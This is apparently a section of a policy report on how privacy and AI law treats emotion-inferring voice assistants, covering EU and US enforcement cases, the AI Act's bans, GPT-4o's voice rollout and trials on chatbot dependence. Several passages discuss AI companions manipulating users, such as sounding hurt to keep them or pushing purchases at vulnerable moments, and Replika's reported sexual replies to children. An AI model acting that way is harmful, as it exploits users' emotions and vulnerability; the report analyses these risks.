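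The EDPB's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary supplied by the Hungarian data protection authority, describes how a bank used software to rank customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Employees used the ranking to decide whom to call back. The bank kept each result with the call recording for 45 days. It did not tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object to it.

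The authority found serious breaches over a long period, although the direct consequence for any one customer might have been no worse than an unexpected phone call. The bank had relied on its legitimate interests, a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own aims against people's rights. DLA Piper's *Record GDPR fine by the Hungarian Data Protection Authority* (2022) explains that a company cannot treat legitimate interest as a last resort when no other basis fits. In its impact assessment, the bank had recognised that the analysis posed a high risk, but it did not put its safeguards into practice.

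In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints (about €650,000 to €700,000 in published conversions), the largest fine it had issued at that time. It ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions unless it could do so in compliance with the GDPR. According to William Fry's *Hungarian Data Protection Authority issues Largest Fine to date to a Bank*, the authority did not consider the analysis unlawful in itself. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision.

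The authority did not find a breach of Article 9. This is consistent with the GDPR's narrow treatment of biometrics, since the bank analysed voices to detect anger, not to identify callers. The case also shows that a regulator can stop emotion analysis because it is secret, has a weak legal basis and gives people no way to object, without classifying a mood as special category data.

### Italy's case against Replika

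In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika, a companion app run by the US company Luka that offers text and voice conversations. The Garante's emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), required Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy immediately. Journalists had reported that the app gave children sexually inappropriate replies. The app asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age, and it did not block users who said they were children.

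The Garante also considered that Luka promoted Replika as a way to track moods, calm anxiety and improve well-being. It concluded that these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people, because they mostly worked by acting on a person's mood. This reasoning is unusually close to the concern about emotional dependence, but the order rested on data protection law and cited Article 9 among the provisions that Luka appeared to have breached.

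Luka responded that it did not collect special category data. It argued that users who mentioned something sensitive in conversation did so spontaneously and had thereby given explicit consent. The consent argument is weak because someone who tells an AI companion about their depression has agreed to a conversation, but not necessarily to every use the company might make of the information.

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the block if Luka met conditions such as a clearer privacy policy, an age check and a waiting period to stop rejected children from immediately entering a new birth date. Almost two years later, in its final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante found that Luka had not matched its uses of data to specific legal bases, had published a privacy policy that was incomplete, misleading and only in English, and had not checked users' ages. The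 fine was €5 million, according to *AI*, the EDPB's notice about the case. Luka has appealed.

The Garante tested the new age checks and found them easy to get round. Children could register with a false date of birth, change it to the real one afterwards and keep their accounts. Those the app had turned away could try again in a private browser window with another email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults.

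Article 9 does not appear among the final infringements, so the decision leaves Luka's argument about spontaneous disclosure unresolved. The Garante also put off a larger issue. Luka said that it improved its model using fragments of conversations, together with users' reactions and their ratings of a conversation as "happy", "neutral" or "sad". It claimed a legitimate interest in doing so and said that it first removed details that could identify people. The Garante reserved a separate investigation into the legal basis for building and running the model. The result could matter to any company that trains an assistant on intimate conversations. (In the United States, advocacy groups challenged Replika under consumer protection law instead.)

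### Children's recordings and Alexa

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, but the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts what online services may collect from children under 13. Under its implementing rules, an audio file containing a child's voice is personal information, even if the company does not create a voiceprint or try to identify anyone.

In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the Justice Department accused Amazon of breaking children's privacy rules with its voice assistant, Alexa. They alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings indefinitely by default and, when parents asked it to delete them, failed to remove all the written transcripts. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training Alexa because children speak differently from adults. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25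 million and to delete inactive child accounts along with certain recordings and location data.

Although the case did not concern emotion, it is relevant to any assistant that stores speech, because stored speech can be labelled for emotion later. Deleting the audio prevents this even if the company later abandons a promise not to analyse emotion. In its guidelines, the EDPB similarly advised companies to delete data once the assistant has answered a request, unless they have a legal basis to keep it for a specific purpose.

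### Illinois and the meaning of "identifier"

The strongest biometric law in the US is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It covers voiceprints, fingerprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, which can be electronic. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data.

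Individuals can sue under the Act without showing harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arose with every scan, which exposed the restaurant chain White Castle to damages that it estimated at more than $17 billion. The state legislature responded in 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. A negligent violation involving 100,000 users could still cost a company $100 million, far more than the fine on Budapest Bank.

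A company whose assistant recognises users by voice probably needs a written release from them under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The law is less clear for an assistant that only analyses emotion. Under the Act, "biometric information" must be used to identify an individual, but the definition of "biometric identifier" lists items such as a voiceprint or a scan of face geometry without that condition. Plaintiffs can therefore argue that software which maps a face to detect a frown has scanned its geometry, whatever the purpose. Companies reply that data which cannot identify anyone is not a biometric identifier.

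In 2024, a federal appeals court in California accepted the companies' argument in *Zellmer v. Meta*. It held that numerical "face signatures" of people without Facebook accounts fell outside the Act because Meta could not use them to identify those people. The decision does not bind Illinois courts.

Other cases have gone better for plaintiffs, at least early on. In 2022 a federal judge in Illinois let a customer proceed with a lawsuit against McDonald's over an automated drive-through system that allegedly extracted features of his voice such as pitch and volume. In 2024 another federal judge there let job applicants pursue claims against HireVue over software that allegedly analysed their faces in video interviews. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim.

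As the Act is currently worded, an assistant that reacts to tone without creating a reusable model of the voice has a good chance of falling outside it. Detailed facial mapping carries more risk because the Act lists scans of face geometry, and the same measurements can often be used to recognise a person.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact. Under that wording, a company that deduced depression from someone's voice could have argued that the recording did not directly reveal it. The Commission dropped the change from its official proposal, which leaves the Court of Justice's broad approach to deduced information in place.

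Other parts of the proposal would still affect voice assistants. One would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems, subject to safeguards and a right to object. Another would create an exemption for special category data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. This could help a company whose training recordings happen to include remarks about illness, but not one whose product is designed to detect depression. A third would let people confirm their identity with biometric data that stays under their sole control, such as a voiceprint stored on their own phone.

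The Commission also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person concerned. A business that received mood scores without names might then fall outside the GDPR, even if the company that supplied the scores knew whose they were. An assistant's provider would gain little, because it usually has an account for each user.

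In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition but supported the exemption for biometric data under a person's own control. The European Parliament and member state governments, which must both approve any amendment, had not yet agreed on a text.

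## Expressive voice models meet the EU's ban on emotion inference, 2024 to early 2025

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), the model could answer speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as people answer each other. The older voice mode, which chained separate models together, took an average of 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. Without those pauses, users had one less reminder that they were talking to a machine. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4 Omni's Voice Capabilities* describes the model laughing, sounding excited and picking up emotion in the presenters' speech during the demonstration. OpenAI did not release the voice features that day. It said they needed more safety work and would come with a fixed set of voices.

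One of those voices, Sky, led to a dispute. Gizmodo's reporter thought the demonstration voice sounded "uncannily like" Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. A week later, Johansson said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her in 2023 to voice the system and she had declined. OpenAI replied that Sky was a different actress's natural voice, not an imitation, but it suspended the voice.

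The dispute was about who controls a likeness, which the EU's rules on emotion do not address. Johansson also said Altman had told her that her voice would be comforting to people. If so, OpenAI was choosing a voice partly for how it would make listeners feel, before the model had responded to anyone's mood.

### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to versions of GPT‑4o between March and June 2024. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), a safety report published that August, notes that some early users spoke as though they had formed a bond with the model. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared harmless but wanted to study what happens over longer periods.

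OpenAI also said that a human-like voice might lead people to trust false answers more, and that users might feel less need for human company, which could help lonely people but harm healthy relationships. It said people might start to interrupt each other more because the model always stops when interrupted, and that a model that remembers personal details and completes tasks could encourage dependence. OpenAI did not measure any of these effects or report how many testers showed signs of attachment, so the system card provides limited evidence of how the voice affected people.

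OpenAI did measure political persuasion, in a survey of more than 3,800 people in US states without competitive Senate races. Audio clips in the model's voice shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations was only 0.8%, and that of the AI clips was slightly negative. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk for persuasion, while the model's text narrowly reached medium. The results are reassuring about brief political messages from an unfamiliar voice, but much less informative about an assistant that someone confides in every evening.

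Most of the other safety tests could not have caught a manipulative tone, such as a wounded voice, because OpenAI usually scored only the words of the model's answers. The company converted written test questions into computer-generated speech and played them to the model, and it acknowledged that these questions might not capture the intonation and emotion of real speech.

OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to refuse to guess some things about a speaker, such as intelligence, religion or personality, and to hedge its answers about others, such as accent. The model handled 84% of such requests correctly, up from 60%. The listed traits do not include emotion. Refusing to infer emotion would have been hard to reconcile with a voice mode that OpenAI was promoting as responsive to feelings.

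### The AI Act's definition and its ban

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, a week before OpenAI published the system card. The Act's bans applied from 2 February 2025. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data.

The word "purpose" in that definition suggests that a voice assistant does not qualify merely because it happens to pick up emotion. "Emotions" include states such as sadness, embarrassment and amusement, but the Act's explanatory recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude the detection of an obvious expression, such as a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

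The AI Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, does not require that the data can identify a person. If a user says "great" in a flat voice after an interview, measurements of that voice can therefore be biometric data under the Act even if they are not under the GDPR.

Article 5(1)(f) bans companies from selling, supplying or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The recitals justify this partly by citing the technology's "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", the criteria Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions in 2019. Poor accuracy would also be a reason to ban emotion recognition in shops and homes, but lawmakers limited the ban to work and education because employers and schools have power over the people they would be analysing. An employee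 cannot easily refuse the software, whereas a customer can often go elsewhere. Emotion recognition in other settings remains legal but counts as high-risk and carries disclosure duties.

The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions". It does not use the defined term "emotion recognition system" or mention biometric data, as the definition does. In the summer of 2024 it was therefore unclear whether the ban covered software that analyses only text, or general-purpose assistants that can infer emotions.

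### Why Europeans waited for Advanced Voice Mode

OpenAI began testing Advanced Voice Mode with a small group of subscribers at the end of July 2024. On 24 September it started releasing the mode to all Plus and Team subscribers except those in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of Advanced Voice to All Plus and Team Subscribers*.

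The same day, Dean Ball, a US technology policy writer, offered an explanation in a post on X, which Windows Central's *ChatGPT's human-like Advanced Voice Mode feature* (2024) reproduces. He argued that on "a strict reading" of the AI Act, the mode was illegal in EU workplaces and schools because it could recognise a user's emotions. On this reading, the law applies to what the system can do, so even if OpenAI sells ChatGPT for drafting emails, a model that detects frustration in an employee's voice and responds to it has inferred an emotion at work.

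Ball's claim was narrower than some of the coverage it inspired. Windows Central ran a headline saying that the EU was reportedly blocking the feature, but in the article it only presumed that the AI Act was the reason. Curtis Wilson, a data scientist at the software company Synopsys, told The Stack that it was unclear whether the Act prohibited the mode. He pointed out that the ban was limited to work and education, and thought OpenAI might simply be cautious. Because of that limit, which Ball had also mentioned, the ban was a poor reason to withhold the mode from people at home.

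A stronger objection to Ball's reading rests on the word "purpose" in Article 3(39). ChatGPT's purpose is to hold conversations and answer questions. It may pick up a sigh while doing so, much as it picks up an accent, without being a product for detecting emotions. This argument also avoids classifying every capable voice model as an emotion recognition system.

But OpenAI's marketing weakened the argument. The Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material. According to ITdaily's *ChatGPT now speaks in Europe as well*, OpenAI had announced in July that the mode responded to users' emotions. A regulator could reasonably conclude that emotional response was part of what OpenAI was selling. OpenAI could reply that it was selling a style of conversation, not reports on users' feelings.

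OpenAI never gave a legal reason for the delay. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Advanced Voice mode is unavailable in the EU* (2024) reports that the company denied the AI Act was responsible and said the Act had not yet been enacted. The Act was already in force, but its ban on emotion inference did not yet apply. OpenAI said only that some places require "additional external reviews" before a launch to check that a product meets local requirements. It did not name the requirements or the reviewers.

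The list of excluded countries partly supports OpenAI's denial, because the AI Act does not apply in the UK or Switzerland. Both have data protection laws similar to the GDPR, so a privacy review is a plausible explanation, though OpenAI did not confirm one. British subscribers got the mode first. OpenAI released it to Plus subscribers in the EU and the other excluded countries on 22 October 2024, four weeks after the main release, according to TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN* (2024). The ban did not apply until three months later, so the release did not settle whether Ball was right.

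### How the Commission interpreted the emotion ban

Regulators were also unsure what the ban meant. On 31 October 2024, the Dutch data protection authority asked the public to comment on its interpretation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, was among those that replied, submitting its comments in December (EPIC, 2024). The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

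The Commission resolved the mismatch in wording by applying the biometric condition of Article 3(39) to the ban. The ban can therefore cover software that infers emotions from a voice, a face or a person's way of typing, but not software that infers them only from the content of written text.

A speech-to-speech model that responds to a sigh is therefore using biometric data, whereas the language model in a chained assistant works only from a transcript. The Commission's example concerns the tone of a written article, but the same reasoning should apply to a transcript, which preserves none of the voice. The ban would then allow an employer to use software to detect signs of anger in transcripts of staff calls but not in the employees' voices, although employees might find the two equally intrusive.

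The European Commission also distinguishes between observing an expression and drawing a conclusion from it. Detecting that someone is smiling is not emotion recognition, but concluding that they are happy is. By analogy, an assistant that whispers because the user is whispering may only be matching an obvious feature of the voice, while one that replies "you don't sound so sure" has drawn a conclusion about the user's state of mind. Many responses are harder to classify. A softer tone, for example, could come from either process. Bird & Bird's *What is an emotion recognition system under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the Act does not specify who must do the inferring. If software reports a smile and a manager concludes that the employee is happy, it is unclear whether the software counts as an emotion recognition system.

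The guidelines apply the ban to many particular situations:

| Use of emotion recognition | Does Article 5(1)(f) ban it? |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Yes |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | No |
| A call centre uses it only to train staff, and the results cannot affect their jobs | No |
| An employer analyses job applicants | Yes |
| A person chooses a language-learning app that uses it | No |
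| A school requires students to use that app | Yes |
| An employer looks for burnout or depression among staff | Yes |
| An autistic employee uses it as an aid | No, under the medical exception |

The distinction between employees and customers is hard to maintain on a phone call, which contains both voices. Conventus Law's *New EU AI Act Guidelines* interprets the guidance as allowing a call centre to analyse customers' emotions only if it does not track employees' emotions at the same time. A company could record the two sides of the call separately and analyse only the customer's. The Commission tolerates some accidental analysis of workers, for example when a system looks for aggressive behaviour in a stadium crowd that includes security guards, provided the operator takes precautions and the guards are not disadvantaged as a result.

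This ban would therefore not have covered the software that Budapest Bank used to rank dissatisfied callers. The Hungarian authority's objections under the GDPR would still apply, because the AI Act does not replace data protection law.

The European Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and general monitoring of stress or well-being does not qualify. "Safety" refers to life and health, so a shop could not use the exception to catch staff who steal. An employer could measure anxiety in a worker who handles dangerous chemicals if the worker's stress created a specific danger, but could not use the results to assess the worker's performance.

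The guidelines put most of the responsibility for general-purpose assistants on the organisations that use them. They say employers and schools should not use a general-purpose system that can infer emotions, unless an exception applies. The provider may not know where its customers use the system, so it can prohibit such uses in its terms, explain the limits in its instructions, and act if it learns of misuse. OpenAI tells customers in its guidance on the AI Act that it has technical safeguards.

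This is closer to Ball's reading than to the argument from purpose, but its scope is unclear. Taken literally, the sentence could stop an employer from giving staff any voice assistant that is able to infer emotions. The explanation that follows refers to using the system's "emotion recognition functionality", which suggests that an employer may provide the assistant as long as nobody uses that function. But a footnote treats a technology's capability to infer emotions as relevant when a company puts it on the market. The ban is probably not aimed at an assistant that replies more gently because an employee dictating a report sounds tired, but the guidelines do not discuss that case.

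### Manipulation and vulnerable users

The AI Act's bans on manipulation apply at home as well as at work and do not depend on biometric data, so a companion app that responds only to text can violate them.

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

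Sounds too quiet to notice are an example of a subliminal technique, and a synthetic voice impersonating a relative is an example of a deceptive one. A sympathetic tone is neither hidden nor necessarily false, so to fall under the ban it would more likely have to count as purposefully manipulative. The ban can cover influence that people notice but cannot resist.

The European Commission does not interpret "purposefully" to mean that a human must have intended the manipulation. A system may learn to manipulate from examples in its training data, or because training on human feedback rewards it, so this interpretation is directly relevant to voice models refined using people's preferences. A company cannot defend itself simply by saying that nobody designed the assistant to sound hurt when users try to leave. Its defence is stronger if the behaviour was incidental and it had taken suitable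 steps to prevent serious harm.

In its account of lawful persuasion, the Commission says a company may analyse customers' emotions to give them better support, if the customers know about it and the analysis serves their interests. It considers a system manipulative if it secretly infers emotions in order to offer a more expensive product when someone is most likely to buy. Article 5(1)(a) applies to such manipulation only if significant harm is likely.

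Article 5(1)(b) protects people from systems that exploit them because of their age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. It also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator does not have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission reasons that people in these groups may already be less able to make one. Its examples include a human-like system that encourages unhealthy attachment in children, and a therapeutic chatbot that pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive products.

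Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation under Article 5(1)(b), because anyone can experience it. This is a large gap for products that offer company. A lonely adult who becomes attached to a companion app must rely on Article 5(1)(a), the general ban on manipulation, unless age, disability or poverty also makes them vulnerable. The Commission says that ban may cover exploiting loneliness.

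### How much harm is significant

The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm, which answers Atabey and colleagues' objection that the draft might not cover money lost through an impulsive purchase. To decide whether harm is significant, a regulator should consider how severe it is, how many people it affects, whether it accumulates, lasts or can be reversed, and how vulnerable the victims are. The harm need not have happened yet, but it must be reasonably likely, and the provider must have been able to foresee it.

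An assistant that promotes its premium plan in a wounded voice when a user sounds upset is probably using a manipulative technique, and it may lead the user to buy something they otherwise would not have. If the user pays for one month and cancels, the loss is small, so Article 5(1)(a), which has a threshold of significant harm, probably does not apply. The case for applying it is much stronger if the assistant does this repeatedly to someone in debt, or makes a user so dependent that they stop seeing friends. EU consumer law has no equivalent threshold, so even the one-month sale might violate it.

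The Commission gives two examples of companion apps that differ mainly in their likely consequences. The ban can cover an app that imitates human speech and emotion, makes users emotionally dependent, and encourages behaviour resembling addiction, with potential harms that include suicidal behaviour. It does not cover a human-like companion that uses affective computing to become more appealing and keep users more engaged, but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

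Both apps could use the same voice model. To tell them apart, a regulator would need evidence about what happens to users over time, which it could not get from the system card or a short demonstration. A provider that tests for dependence and limits harmful behaviour can more easily show that it took reasonable precautions, but if its tests reveal harm, it can no longer call that harm unforeseeable.

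### Enforcement

National market surveillance authorities enforce these bans and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. EU countries had until 2 August 2025, six months after the bans began to apply, to designate the authorities.

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses the Commission's call-centre example in *Prohibited practices*, a sign that national authorities may follow the guidelines even though they are not binding.

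Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach, but breaches involving voice assistants are hard to recognise. An employee who hears a gentler reply cannot tell whether the assistant inferred distress, matched the volume of their voice or responded to their words. The authority would have to examine the system and the provider's records to find out.

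## Experiments on voice, loneliness and emotional dependence, 2025 to 2026

The EU's ban on manipulative AI took effect in February 2025, and the Commission's guidelines treated emotional dependence as one of the harms that could put a companion app in breach. OpenAI's 2024 system card had offered little more than a few testers' remarks on whether an expressive voice makes people dependent. In March 2025, researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a randomised trial of that question.

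### The four-week trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 adults in the United States who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each of which paired one of three versions of the chatbot with one of three kinds of conversation. Every version ran on GPT-4o.

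One version was ordinary text ChatGPT. The other two used Advanced Voice Mode and differed only in their written instructions. The "engaging" voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", to express feelings openly and to reflect the user's emotions. The "neutral" voice was instructed to be formal and efficient and to keep the same tone whatever the user felt. Because the instructions changed the assistant's words as well as its tone of voice, the trial cannot isolate the effect of tone of voice.

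A third of the participants could talk about anything. Another third received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

The researchers measured four outcomes by questionnaire, averaging the answers into a score for each:

- **Loneliness**, from 1 to 4, uses eight statements such as "I feel left out".
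- **Socialising**, from 0 to 5, uses six questions about how many relatives and friends a person has seen lately, can confide in or could ask for help. It measures the size of someone's circle more than the time they spend with it.
- **Emotional dependence**, from 1 to 5, uses five statements, including "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot" and one about unbearable emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant. The researchers adapted them from a scale about dependence on other people.
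- **Problematic use**, from 1 to 5, uses eleven statements about compulsive use, such as losing sleep over the chatbot or hiding the extent of one's use from family.

People in the text group used ChatGPT for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging one. Participants were randomly assigned to a version, so the engaging voice probably led people to use ChatGPT for longer. But some of the gap may come from how time was measured, because the researchers had to estimate time spent on text from the messages.

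### What the coefficients mean

Fang and colleagues used regression, which estimates how much one factor matters while holding others constant. In the table below, the two voice columns give the difference in final score between voice and text users with the same daily use, first score, age, gender and type of conversation. The last column gives the difference in final score associated with an increase in daily use of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average), not one minute.

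| Outcome | Average first score | Neutral voice, compared with text | Engaging voice, compared with text | One standard deviation more daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | 2.22 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | 3.23 | no significant difference | no significant difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | 1.45 | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | 1.20 | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

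With usage time held constant, both voices were associated with slightly less dependence than text, while longer daily use was associated with more. All these differences are small. The dependence score averages five answers, so a one-point change in one answer changes the score by 0.2. The engaging voice's difference from text, −0.11, is what would result if just over half of its users marked one statement one point lower. For the neutral voice's −0.07, about a third of its users would have to do so. Someone whose daily use was two standard deviations above average would score about 0.2 higher than an average user, equivalent to one point on one statement.

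The average first score was 1.45, which shows that most people disagreed with most of the statements. Such a small average shift could come from a slight change in many people or a large change in a few, and the second would be more worrying.

The voice results are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Fang and colleagues list 981 observations for this regression, but its degrees of freedom (4,896) fit a dataset of 4,905 rows, or five per participant. If the analysis counted everyone five times, it made the estimates look more than twice as precise as they were. Another regression in the paper that adds participants' characteristics has the wider margins of error expected with 981 people. In that regression, the engaging voice is still associated with less dependence than text, but the neutral voice's result is not significant at the usual threshold, and neither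 voice makes a significant difference to loneliness. A model of all the weekly scores finds no significant difference between voice and text on any outcome. The link between longer use and greater dependence appears in all three analyses.

Because the regression holds time constant, the −0.11 compares people who talk to the chatbot for the same length of time. If the engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them more dependent, the regression leaves out that effect of the voice. A company therefore cannot use the −0.11 to predict whether adding an engaging voice to its product would make customers more or less dependent overall. The estimate also leaves out any change during the first week, because the researchers first measured dependence after participants had used the chatbot for a week.

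### Heavy use, and the neutral voice

According to the paper's abstract, the advantages of voice "diminished at high usage levels", but in the detailed results this applies mainly to the neutral voice. Its small advantage over text on problematic use disappeared at about one standard deviation above average daily use, and beyond that point its users showed more problematic use than text users. Heavy users of the neutral voice also socialised less. The engaging voice showed no significant pattern of this kind, and neither voice's advantage on emotional dependence shrank significantly with heavier use.

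Fang and colleagues suggest that the neutral voice may have done badly because it gave people so little support. They used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages, and it classified 29% of the neutral voice's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 47% for text. But 14% of the engaging voice's messages missed that the user was uncomfortable or needed space, compared with 3% in text, perhaps because a spoken reply can cut people off before they finish a thought.

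Participants also disclosed more about themselves in text than in speech. The researchers attribute this to people being able to type privately in places where they would not want to be overheard. The result is evidence against the common assumption that a more human-sounding assistant always draws more emotion out of its users.

Longer use of the chatbot was more strongly linked to dependence among people given impersonal topics than among those who chose their own, so dependence did not come mainly from emotional conversations. Someone who asks an assistant for advice on every decision, for example, may come to need it without ever confiding in it.

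### What the trial cannot establish

Participants were randomly assigned a version, but they chose how long to use it after a required five minutes. Average daily use ranged from about one minute to almost 28. A person who talks for 28 minutes may become dependent as a result, may talk that long because they are already dependent, or may have had a bad month that led to both. To find out whether time itself matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different lengths of use.

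The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Across all participants, loneliness and socialising each fell by an average of 0.02 points a week, but holidays or the season, rather than ChatGPT, could have caused either change. The trial can therefore compare versions of a chatbot with one another, but it cannot show whether chatbots relieve loneliness or keep people from their friends.

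Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 met the conditions for finishing, which excluded anyone who missed three daily sessions in a row. If people who disliked one version dropped out more often than people who disliked another, the remaining groups were no longer strictly comparable. Most of those who finished had never used a companion chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about people who use one every evening.

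### Emotional use of ChatGPT outside the laboratory

In a parallel study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) examined how people use ChatGPT when they aren't assigned a topic or a version of it. Automated classifiers analysed more than three million real conversations, which no human read. Each classifier was a language model given a question, such as whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. The classifiers worked from transcripts, so they would have missed the tone when a user said something cheerful in a miserable voice.

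In a preliminary sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice as in text. But when the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, voice users did not clearly show more emotion. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. The older, chained voice mode, which lost the user's tone, triggered the classifiers slightly more often than Advanced Voice Mode did, which supports this inference. However, Advanced Voice Mode had only recently launched, and people may still have been getting used to it.

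The emotional conversations were concentrated among a few people. The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, and most of them hardly ever triggered the classifiers. The top tenth showed emotional signs regularly, and a handful of users showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, the signs became more frequent in a minority of heavy users and stayed level or declined in the rest. The study cannot show whether the assistant or something else in the users' lives caused the increases.

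The same concentration appeared in the trial. The 10% of participants who used ChatGPT most reported significantly more dependence and less socialising at the end than at the start. The most common condition in that group, the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, was also the one most like a commercial voice assistant. A product can therefore affect a small group badly even when the average across all users looks reassuring.

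### OpenAI's estimates of emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations, a much narrower test than whether they enjoy the conversation. Platformer calculated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users was 1.2 million people.

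Because emotional attachment is rare, even a low error rate could distort this estimate, just as it can make a distress detector's alarms unreliable. If the detection system wrongly flagged one in every thousand unattached users, and OpenAI did not correct for this, those errors would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. The system could also miss people who never mention their attachment. OpenAI acknowledges that its system produces false alarms and that its figures will probably change. It did not break the figures down by voice and text.

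OpenAI also reported that a model update had reduced undesirable replies in such conversations by about 80%. That figure reflects the company's own standards for answering attached users and does not measure whether those users became less attached. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult prompts found a smaller improvement, with 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o gave. They agreed only 71% to 77% of the time across the sensitive topics they reviewed, so even experts disagree about how an assistant should respond.

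OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but gave no new estimate of attachment. If the share had stayed the same, it would have represented about 1.35 million people.

### Five weeks of using chatbots for support

The MIT and OpenAI trial had no group that carried on as normal, but an earlier text-only experiment did. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to use ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day, while another 60 people used the internet and AI as usual, over five weeks in the summer of 2024.

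Attachment to AI rose by 32.99 percentage points in the active group, and the sense that the AI was empathetic rose by 25.8 points. These changes are far larger than any in the MIT and OpenAI trial, but the study's design also made them more likely. Chandra and colleagues deliberately recruited lonelier people, and one activity they suggested was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. People who spend a month trying to befriend a chatbot may well report feeling attached to it. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, since active users rated the chatbot they had been using and the others rated AI in general. The attachment question also didn't cover whether people would be distressed without the chatbot, as a measure of dependence would.

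### Whom people would rather talk to

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* looks at whether people come to prefer AI when they need support, an earlier sign of change. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that many people never set out to confide in a chatbot. They ask for help with a tense email, mention the quarrel behind it, and find the reply comforting. They are then more likely to return to the chatbot the next time something goes wrong.

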